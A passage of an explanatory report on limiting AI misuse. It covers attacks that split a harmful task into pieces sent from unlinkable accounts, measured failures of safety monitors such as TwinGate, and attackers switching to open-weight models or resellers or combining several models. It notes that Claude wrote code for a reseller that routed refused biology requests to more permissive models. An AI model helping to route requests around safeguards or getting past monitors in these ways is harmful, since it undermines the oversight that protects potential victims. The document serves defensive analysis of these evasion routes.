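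Real traffic probably falls somewhere between the two. The researchers tried hundreds of random ways of grouping the harmless customers, with a 1% cap on wrongly blocked matching requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and in nine out of ten groupings the rate was between 36% and 91%. When attackers could try each piece sixteen times, the median rose to almost 99%.

Public data can't show how many of a provider's harmless customers are regulars. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence by testing whether a provider could recognise its known users from the text of their requests alone, after an intermediary had removed names and network addresses. The method correctly attributed at least one conversation to 50% to 75% of the known users of coding agents, but to only about 10% of general chat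 users at best.

Those results suggest that programmers are easier to recognise than other customers, which is encouraging for defenders worried about hacking. But the coding test had only about 30 known users, and the method wrongly matched up to 10% of people it had no records of. A provider that relied on this evidence would link many accounts that belong to different people.

Pham and colleagues also describe startups that sell anonymous access to leading models. Customers buy credits, and the startups forward their requests without identifying the sender. Many customers presumably just want privacy, but to the provider they look like the attacker's new accounts. The more of them there are, the closer the provider gets to the 17.5% case.

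The rule about newcomers also burdens honest customers, since all of them are new at some point. A student in the first week of a security course would get more refusals than a company that has had an account for years.

### Ten policies on the same requests

The formula assumes that the defender knows what each request is for, but real monitors have to infer this from the text. The researchers therefore also tested ten policies on actual requests, including one with no monitor. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

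The test included an adapted version of the clustering monitor from the University of Pennsylvania. It also included a monitor that *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) had introduced four months earlier with much better results.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the attacker had one try at each piece. Three of the monitors went over the 1% cap because the researchers set the thresholds on separate data.

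| What the monitor uses | Attacks that succeeded | Matching harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| A standard safety filter on the current request | 100% | 0% |
| Learned intent (TwinGate) | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests | 100% | 0% |
| A running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Descriptions of known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
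| A log of what each request provides | 100% | 0% |
| A list of known operations | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Perfect knowledge of operations, all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |

The running summary was the only monitor that stopped any attacks while staying within both caps, and it stopped about one in 42. Several of the other monitors could meet the caps only with thresholds so high that they never blocked a request.

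The last row shows an idealized monitor, which the researchers gave the correct operation for every request. It still had to block more than a fifth of the matching harmless requests, partly because it had to decide on each request as it arrived. With hindsight, blocking 17.1% of the same requests would have been enough. When the researchers had the monitor keep a separate record for each account, an attacker who used a new account every time always succeeded.

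The monitors were then tested on 11 families of tasks that were new to them. Every monitor that stayed within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed. The running summary cut attack success to 2.5%, but only by blocking 65% of the matching harmless requests. With thresholds chosen specifically for these tasks, the lowest attack success rate was 96% under a 1% cap and 60% under a 10% cap.

The monitors could often identify what a request was for. Five of the eight scoring methods almost always scored requests for the listed operations higher than unrelated requests. But the monitors could barely distinguish an attacker's request from a harmless request for the same thing. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the unfamiliar tasks, the typical monitor was only about 3% more likely to block the attacker's request than the harmless one.

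The four monitors that used a language model as judge all ran on a small, two-billion-parameter model. A stronger model would interpret the requests better, and the perfect-knowledge monitor shows roughly how much that could improve the monitors' performance.

### Why TwinGate did so much better in its own test

TwinGate also assumes that attackers can't be linked, and it ignores accounts. It looks for requests that serve the same harmful goal, even if they are about different subjects. Bowen Sun is the first author of both papers.

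To do this, Sun and colleagues trained their own model to turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers of the kind the clustering monitor also compares. Training moved the embeddings for pieces of the same harmful goal closer together and moved those for harmless requests away from them. TwinGate first checks whether a new request means almost the same as an earlier one, and if so repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise it compares the new request's embedding with every stored one and blocks the request if any is very close.

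The first piece of an attack gets through because there is nothing to compare it with. In one test, TwinGate first blocked an attack at the second or third piece, on average.

Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate on a tenth of a collection of 3.62 million requests, using harmful goals that were not in its training data. It blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful goals and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a live test against attacking software, it cut the attacks' success rate from about 99% to 9%. Attackers who knew exactly how it worked succeeded at most 18% of the time, and more attempts didn't help them. TwinGate also needs little computing power, handling more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics chips.

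The two papers differ mainly in the harmless requests they used. TwinGate's came from public collections of coding exercises, general questions and everyday chats. Many were parts of larger harmless projects, so the test did check whether TwinGate mistook ordinary multi-step work for an attack. But they weren't chosen to match the pieces requested in the attacks. The later test included at least ten harmless requests for each operation an attacker needed.

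Similarly, a shop assistant in a city garden centre would notice somebody buying a tonne of fertiliser, but one in a farming town would not, because they sell that much every day. TwinGate's result is good evidence about settings like the city, where suspicious requests stand out, but little evidence about settings like the farming town, where many legitimate users make similar requests.

Independent evidence also suggests that look-alike requests are the main difficulty. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search a provider's history for other pieces of the same task. They hid the pieces among 50,000 real requests, and the model's top result belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 91.0% when they added pieces of 24 other tasks, and to 77.2% when they added five look-alikes for each request, similar in meaning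 but from other tasks.

Performance fell most on harmful tasks. With both additions, the five search models that Liao and colleagues compared found another piece of the right harmful task only 51% to 62% of the time. The study's look-alike requests only resembled the pieces of an attack, whereas the Johns Hopkins requests asked for exactly the same thing, which makes them even harder to tell apart. 50,000 requests is also tiny compared with a large provider's traffic, so volume might matter more in practice than it did in this test.

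TwinGate's complete failure in the later test probably exaggerates its weakness. The researchers used the public version without retraining it, and their initial setup read only the first 64 tokens of requests that typically ran to more than 1,300. After fixing this, they still found no setting that blocked anything while meeting both caps. Settings that met only the cap on matching requests blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. Retraining TwinGate on long programming requests might have helped it interpret them, but couldn't have enabled it to identify who was pooling the answers.

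### How much weight the limit can bear

The formula is proved from its assumptions, so the conclusion holds wherever they do. The most important assumption is that harmless customers also want every piece an attacker needs. If only attackers want one of the pieces, the defender can block it without turning away any harmless customers. Such pieces seem unlikely in ordinary programming, where many kinds of projects use the same small tools. They may be more common in parts of biology where few people have a legitimate reason to ask, and a monitor could do much better there than the results on the 91 tasks suggest.

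All 91 were synthetic computer-security tasks that ran only in a closed test environment. The researchers started with 491 tasks and left out 229 where splitting failed even with no monitor, because the pieces didn't work or didn't fit together. The 100% in the table therefore describes tasks already known to split well, and somebody with a new task would fail more often.

AI models wrote the matching harmless requests by putting the attacker's request into an innocent setting. The researchers then checked that the answer contained the same working code. This makes the comparison tightly controlled, but real customers might word their requests differently or ask for slightly different code that is useless to an attacker.

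The harmless requests were also flawed because they all opened with the same background text. The four monitors with a language-model judge read only the first 400 characters of each request, so they almost never reached the question. When the researchers removed the text and scored the requests again, the monitors could no longer distinguish the attack requests from the harmless ones, which supports the main argument. But the success rates in the table come from the original requests, so those four rows are less reliable than the formula.

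People could also disagree about whether wrongly refusing 17% or 25% is too much. The rate applies only to matching requests, which made up 0.061% of the harmless traffic in one of the tests. A monitor with perfect knowledge that blocked a quarter of them would wrongly refuse about 155 of every million harmless requests. Many providers would accept that in return for stopping every attack on the list.

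*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* rejects this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic makes any monitor look less disruptive without changing which attacks succeed. As with the clustering monitor, most of the wrong refusals would affect programmers and security staff. The list behind the 155 had only 38 operations, and a provider would need a far longer one to cover every way of attacking a computer.

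### What escapes the result

This limit on monitoring holds only while the provider doesn't know who pools the answers and users can freely create new identities. If the provider knew who was pooling answers, it could wait until a coalition requested its last piece and block only that request. This would stop every attack in the test without refusing any harmless customers.

No provider will get that far, but any reliable way of linking accounts helps. Linking requires information from outside the requests, such as a checked document, a payment record or a credential that each person can hold only once. Even if this doesn't directly expose the attacker, anything that helps the provider recognise harmless regular users moves it towards the 0.8% case, even without learning their names. Anthropic's lower starting limits for some new customers are a mild version of the same idea. A thief with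 a stolen key to an old account would still get past such a rule, because they would look like a regular user.

Making new identities expensive limits how many accounts and attempts an attacker can afford. On the unfamiliar tasks, an attacker who used a new identity for every request needed an average of about 3.5 identities per task with no monitor, and 5.4 against the strictest practical monitor. If each identity cost $30, as in the earlier example of an identity check, that would add roughly $100 to $160 per task. This might deter someone merely curious, but not a criminal who expects to make thousands from a break-in. Monitoring and pricing strengthen each other, because each blocked request may force the attacker to pay for another identity.

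A provider can also limit what people do with the answers. It could run an agent's code only in a closed environment, restrict the tools the agent can use, or let it test only systems that the customer has permission to test. An attacker might then collect all the pieces and still be unable to use them. These controls suit agents that work through the provider's own systems, but they don't stop someone from copying an answer and using it elsewhere.

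## Open-weight models and other providers as alternative sources

Every safeguard described so far works only on requests sent to a provider that uses it. If one company refuses a misuser, they can switch to another with looser rules or run a model on their own computer, much as Mexican imports replaced methamphetamine from small American labs. How much this weakens a limit depends mostly on how good the alternative is. Researchers now measure the quality of alternatives fairly often for hacking, but much less often for biology.

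### Who can see a downloaded model at work

Requests to an open-weight model stay on the user's own machines, so the developer can't count them, read them or find out who sent them. A developer could publish the model with a program that counts requests and reports back, but the user could run the model in a different program. A licence can forbid misuse, though the developer would have to learn of a breach some other way.

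Honest users like open-weight models for some of the same reasons as people who misuse them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting and a model that no provider can change or withdraw as benefits, and some of AISI's safety research needs access to the weights.

The best open models are too big for an ordinary computer, so many users need another company's help running them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran the model on cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. The companies that help users run these models can see different things depending on what they provide.

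| Company | What it can usually see | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Website that offers the files | Who downloaded them, if it requires an account | Remove the files, but not existing copies |
| Cloud company that rents out chips | The customer, the payments and the amount of computing | Close the account if somebody reports misuse |
| Company that runs the model and sells its answers | Every request and answer | Count, refuse, monitor and ban |

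A company that sells access to an open-weight model can monitor and restrict its customers much as Anthropic or OpenAI can. But it can't keep a banned customer away from the model, because other companies can run the same weights. A customer who finds all of these companies too strict can rent chips and run the model directly. The cloud company can then see that the chips are busy, but their activity looks much the same whether the model is writing malware or summarising invoices.

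A misuser who wants no other company involved can run a smaller model on their own computer. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models' performance within a year or less. Complete privacy therefore means using a model up to about a year behind the leading ones.

### What a limit takes away

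Uplift is how much more a misuser achieves with a given model than without it. Somebody who loses access to a guarded model can still use a freely available one, so for a limit the useful comparison is

uplift = s(guarded) − s(free)

where s is the success rate at the same harmful task with each model. The first rate assumes that the misuser gets past the guarded model's safeguards.

ExploitBench, one of the tests CAISI ran, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the general public can't use, scored 57.2%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. CAISI tested Mythos Preview with its outer layer of safeguards switched off, so its score is roughly what a misuser who evaded them could expect. The uplift over GLM-5.2 is large, at 35.8 percentage points.

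Suppose these scores were chances of success, which is a simplification because the test gives partial credit. In 1,000 attempts, misusers would succeed 572 times with Mythos Preview and 214 times with GLM-5.2. A limit that moved all 1,000 attempts from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.2 would prevent 358 successes, and one that moved half of the attempts would prevent 179.

The gap between models is narrow on FrontierScience, a set of harmless olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology that stand in here for a dangerous task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, an uplift of 4.5 points. Even a perfect limit on GPT-5.5 would therefore prevent only 45 successes in 1,000 attempts. The standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, so the true gap might be zero. Yet the limit would inconvenience honest scientists as much as it would if the gap were wide.

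The gap depends on the task as well as the models. Against a website with almost no protection, both models would succeed nearly every time, so the uplift would be close to zero. A limit on the stronger model matters most for tasks that only the stronger model can do.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap as the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

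On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. In one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months in AISI's tests.

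| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Hacking, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI (October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

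The newest estimate of the lag is longer than most of the others, which may only reflect a different set of tests. But two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, both in April 2026. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match them. If open models had not done so by October, a longer lag would be expected.

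Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model towards a test they can see, or train on its questions by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored about 12 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a public programming test and 19 points below on one that CAISI keeps private.

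None of these measurements shows how large the lag is in biology, and AISI says its hacking results can't be extended to other subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Opus 4.8 and about four points below GPT-5.5. That suggests a small gap in book knowledge, but it is weak evidence of whether a model could help somebody whose experiment keeps failing. CAISI's separate biology test measured whether models would answer sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 did so more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

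### Recorded moves from one model to another

The clearest case of displacement between models involves the covert platform for life scientists described earlier, many of whose users were virologists. Its developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Investigators were led to the platform in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that might make it spread more easily and evade immunity.

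After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developer changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. An automatic test failed if a request that Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The research continued. Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists intended harm, but the case shows how easily a reseller can automate the switch to other models for all its customers.

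Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the Chinese company behind the GLM models, switched models for a similar reason when it tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards made the copying less effective until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that Anthropic was still selling, and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought both had weaker safeguards.

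GLM-5.3 later became the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. Nobody has shown how much the copying contributed to this. If it contributed a lot, then one company's weakly guarded model helped create an unguarded model that anyone can use.

An attacker also used GLM-5.3 in a series of break-ins at South Korean financial companies in late September and early October 2026. The security company CrowdStrike identified the infrastructure behind the break-ins (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). According to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker found and exploited weaknesses mainly with ARTEX, an open-source hacking agent running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Claude Code, running some sessions on GLM-5.3 and others on Grok 4.6, a commercial American model, and asked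 Claude for help finding online groups that trade stolen data.

Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so its presence on an attacker's server doesn't prove that Anthropic received the requests. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that CrowdStrike's published findings don't show which model ran the remaining sessions. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, at least one company could have read the requests, even though anyone can download some of DeepSeek's models.

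These records show that someone combined several sources, but not that a refusal led them to do so. The attacker may simply have picked cheap tools that worked. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, answered, "All of it." But Meyers also blamed the poor security of the systems that the attacker broke into, several of which were side systems for employees or loan brokers. The uplift over having no AI was evidently large, but a guarded model may have added close to nothing over a free one, because the free tools were enough for such weak targets.

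Other investigators have seen attackers compare models. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one who relied on DeepSeek, set up four other Chinese models and tested Western ones only a little. Cisco Talos, another security research group, saw one attacker abandon a model that refused. But Talos also found that most attackers got the model to comply just by saying they had permission. Attackers have little reason to switch models when safeguards are that weak, so the shortage of recorded switching doesn't necessarily mean they would stay if safeguards were stronger.

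The record also leaves out anyone who started with a private model. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had used or experimented with models on its own machines, which would have left no trace with any AI provider.

### Using several models at once

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own. They can give the hard but harmless parts of a task to a strong model with safeguards and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model.

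This changes the uplift calculation. If a guarded model refuses only openly harmful requests, the misuser can still use it for the rest, so the refusals prevent only

s(guarded) − s(combined)

and the combination usually does better than the free model alone, as it did in the twelve-call experiment. To get the full benefit of the gap, the provider would have to stop the harmless-looking requests as well.

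Real operations already divide work this way. The fraudsters behind the fake dating apps used Claude for the conversations, a small model from another provider to suggest replies for their human workers, and a third model for the profile pictures. In a hacking campaign against governments, a DeepSeek model planned the attack and Claude Code ran the commands, according to Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*.

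It can be unclear which model a person is using. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. Somebody who switched from Claude to DeepSeek might therefore still have had some requests sent to Claude. Claude's safeguards would have applied to those requests, but Anthropic's records would have shown a reseller's account instead of the person asking.

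### Whether limits are still worth having

The case against limits is that if a free model is nearly as good and nobody can recall it, a limit on the guarded model burdens honest customers every day and delays a determined misuser by perhaps an afternoon. The people most able to switch are also likely to be the most capable attackers. This argument is hard to rebut where the guarded model gives misusers little extra help.

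It does assume that everyone moves, though. Suppose a limit blocks a group of misusers and a share d of them switch to the free model, while the rest give up. Their average success rate then falls by

s(guarded) − d × s(free)

With the narrow gap above and d = 1, the fall is 4.5 points. If only 80% switch (d = 0.8), the fall is 79.0 − 0.8 × 74.5 = 19.4 points, more than four times as much. A small share of people giving up can therefore matter more than the difference between the models. Nobody has measured d for AI, but it is probably close to 1 for a state hacking group and lower for an angry teenager. A reseller with an automatic fallback raises d because its customers don't have to do anything to switch.

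Delay is useful if defenders take advantage of it. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. If defenders repaired a tenth of the remaining weaknesses each month, 35% would be left when the open models caught up after a ten-month lag, 48% after seven months, and 66% after four.

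Even a long lag does little good if repairs reach users slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks in six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had already published the fixes in Firefox's code, but users had not yet received the update. For flaws like these, delaying the attacker by a few days might be enough, but a hospital with old equipment may need years.

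Misusers who switch to another source may also get worse help. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Safeguards on its stronger models confined the work to two old or small ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, and much less than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, but its estimate fits what those models could do. The limit on help also depended on the researcher staying with Claude, since a good open model might have helped more.

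The argument from cost is weak because open models are cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The average cost of a success is the cost of each attempt divided by its probability of success. GLM-5.2 would therefore be cheaper per success than Opus if it succeeded more than about 54% as often, and V4-Pro would be cheaper if it succeeded more than about 1.4% as often.

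That calculation counts only the money lost on failed attempts. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, a weaker model that needs ten attempts gives the victim ten chances to notice. Setting up and running a private model also takes some skill, though hosting companies and resellers do most of that work.

Moving to another model or provider can also leave traces. Anthropic discovered the whole platform through the blocked grant application, and warned other AI companies and the authorities. In the South Korean case, CrowdStrike found the attacker's session histories in folders left open on the internet, including a request that contained personal details probably belonging to the attacker. A more careful attacker, using a private model and a properly secured server, would have left much less for CrowdStrike to find.

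A limit can also deprive a provider of information, just as automatic blocking of pseudoephedrine sales deprived the police of it. Somebody who moves to a private model no longer shows up in any provider's records. When a refusal would hardly reduce what a misuser can do, a provider may sometimes do more good by watching the account for a while and reporting it, but not when the model's help would make the misuser much more capable.

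### What developers can do before release

Any protection for an open-weight model has to be in its files before release. The usual method is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks without stating a bad purpose. These results are a best case, because anyone who runs the model can remove the refusals.

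Filtering the training data is a more thorough safeguard, because a model can't provide information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through as many as 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier protections, added after training, had failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

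This is probably the most promising result for open release, but it has two limits. That much extra training takes less than a day on one data-centre chip for a model this small, so we don't know from this test how the method would hold up against a well-funded group. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the request or through a search tool, so filtering helps most when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

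Filtering would help much less with hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same skills as writing and repairing it. Reasoning is also difficult to filter out. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about either. The stronger model's safeguards don't carry over to the model trained on its answers.

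A developer can also test the worst case. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks. That version fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk level. It may have been slightly better at biology than the open models already available. These results helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss.

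That comparison applies the uplift formula to a release instead of a limit. It is reasonable for any single decision, but ten releases could each add four points to what misusers can do, for a total of 40, without any one of them looking important. A developer that compares its model only with the latest rival open-weight model would never notice the total increase. Also comparing the model with a fixed level of danger would avoid this problem.

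Staged release means giving access to a few people first and to more people later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over about nine months. With today's models, a developer could start with selected defenders, then sell API access, and publish the weights only after months of watching how people misuse the model. Anthropic used the first stage for Mythos Preview and had seen no attempts to copy that model by September 2026.

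Releasing a model in stages helps only if somebody uses the time between stages. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its files at the end of July 2026, but AISI planned to run its hacking tests only after the files were out. By then, a bad result could warn defenders but couldn't stop the release.

Withdrawing a tool after its public release achieves little. After the South Korean attacks, ARTEX's developer closed the project and promised no more public versions or support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Without regular updates, existing copies may become less useful, but anyone who had already downloaded ARTEX could keep using it.

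People disagree about how cautious developers should be. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different victims. A company like Hugging Face can use a new open model in its defences within hours, while a hospital faces attacks long before it benefits from the model.

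For now the decision rests almost entirely with developers. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but so far it reportedly doesn't cover open ones. Even if it did, an American review would not bind the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models in these tests.

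## Licensed access, shared reports and checks on physical steps

A usage limit treats every account alike, applies at only one company, and has no effect on an answer the user has already copied. Regulators of precursors faced similar gaps and responded with prescriptions and licences, reports from sellers, and controls on the materials. AI companies now license some users and share a little of what they learn about banned users, but they depend on other industries to check physical steps.

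### Vetted users

Most of the licensing is in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's ordinary models block most security work for this reason. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone can still use Claude to look for weaknesses in their own source code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. Claude's safeguards may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to prove a weakness is real by exploiting it.

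People who need that kind of help can apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic introduced in October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens up | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming weaknesses | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
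| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

Individuals show a passport or another government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Companies give their legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also prove it does this work, for example with a recognised accreditation. A small firm without an accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with professional certificates.

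Anthropic's conditions for members address some of the problems described earlier. Members must let Anthropic keep their conversations so that it can monitor them for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. API keys on the lowest tier must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic won't accept them on that tier. The hackers who used a stolen key for three weeks would have lost it within a week. Members also need separate approval to serve customers, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let those customers instruct the model directly. This rule prohibits the reseller's business, though a dishonest member could break it.

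OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Blue members get fewer refusals from some models, but Blue membership alone doesn't loosen the standard safeguards on the newest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The looser settings are off by default, so even approved members have to turn them on.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they go through government ID and KYC checks. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that such measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

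### How this differs from a prescription

Licensing should make monitoring easier because the provider would know more of its customers. In the Johns Hopkins calculation, a provider that recognised its honest customers could stop every attack with far fewer wrong refusals. With licensing, the provider can help a vetted tester with a request that it would refuse from a newcomer.

Licensed access works only for requests the ordinary model refuses. Much of a split hacking task is plain programming, which users can request without a licence.

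In Oregon, the doctor who decided whether to prescribe pseudoephedrine didn't sell it, and a patient who disagreed could try another doctor. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, each judge applicants for their own products. The only outside reviewer is the US government, which helps review each organisation for Anthropic's top tier. A rejected applicant to Anthropic can try again after seven days. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt at verification, but its support staff can't override the result.

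Vetting can also let in the wrong person. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic describes a hacker, apparently connected to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who had helped to steal data from thousands of organisations. The hacker claimed to have earned bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report weaknesses, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic invites bounty hunters, among others, to apply for Defense Access. The hacker's record of bounties would have been real, like Breivik's farm, and a public record of this kind is useful evidence in an application.

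Honest people can fail to qualify for access for reasons unrelated to their intentions. Anthropic's programme excludes free accounts, and a testing firm with no track record will struggle to get beyond the lowest tier. Anthropic is also wary of organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and of places where a government could force a company to hand over its access. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 and people in some regions. A student in an excluded region who is good at finding security flaws may find it simplest to download GLM-5.3.

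There is very little evidence on how often these decisions are wrong. Neither company's help pages give approval or refusal rates. OpenAI says a technical error in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Blue members, who had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining it.

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German security researcher Sebastian van de Meer (2026) recounts how Claude's safeguards stopped an answer during a session in which he had no offensive purpose, and a weaker model took over. He had run into the same block several times while tracing a bug in an operating system. The safeguards check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something he never typed may have triggered them. He applied to the verification program that day with his ID, a description of his work, and links to his blog and public profiles. He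 didn't resent the block, and wrote that he would have worried more if there hadn't been one.

Van de Meer could show them a blog going back to 2003. Anthropic warns that members may still see refusals after approval, even for work their tier allows.

### What providers tell one another

One company's licensing rules don't affect what a customer it has banned does at another company. European shops must report suspicious chemical purchases within 24 hours. But Anthropic says it shared intelligence about the cases in its September report with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves much to its own judgement.

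The main place for AI companies to share information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. The forum has run several information-sharing efforts, but its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify model-copying campaigns, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter" them.

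The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies could usefully share account identifiers, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies that receive the same prompt get the same code, so they can find the match without showing each other the prompt.

Hashes are useful against copying campaigns, which often repeat the same prompts. They are much less useful against task splitting, because the pieces of a task are worded differently, and changing even one word produces a completely different hash. Hashing also does little to keep short or common prompts private, since anyone can hash likely prompts and look for a match.

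None of this resembles the log that American pharmacies share. A pharmacist gets an answer while the customer waits, because every pharmacy records the same product in grams and checks the same kinds of identity document. AI companies have no agreed way to measure how suspicious a customer's use is, and many of their customers have never shown identification. An AI information sharing and analysis centre is planned, according to ProMarket, but it would spread warnings about security threats rather than keep a running record of customers.

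Some arithmetic shows what a faster system might achieve. Suppose five companies each refuse a particular misuser 90% of the time, independently of one another. If they share nothing, the misuser can try them in turn, and the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If the first company's refusal alerted the other four and they refused too, the misuser would succeed only when the first company accepted, which would happen 10% of the time. This assumes the companies can recognise the same person, which is the hard part.

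Sharing reports would also spread mistakes. If each company wrongly flags 1% of its honest customers, someone who uses all five would have about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of losing every account at once. If Anthropic had automatically passed on the bans it later reversed, some of those people would have lost other services while they waited for an appeal. Companies should therefore respond to a shared warning by looking more closely at the account rather than banning it immediately.

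### The objection from competition law

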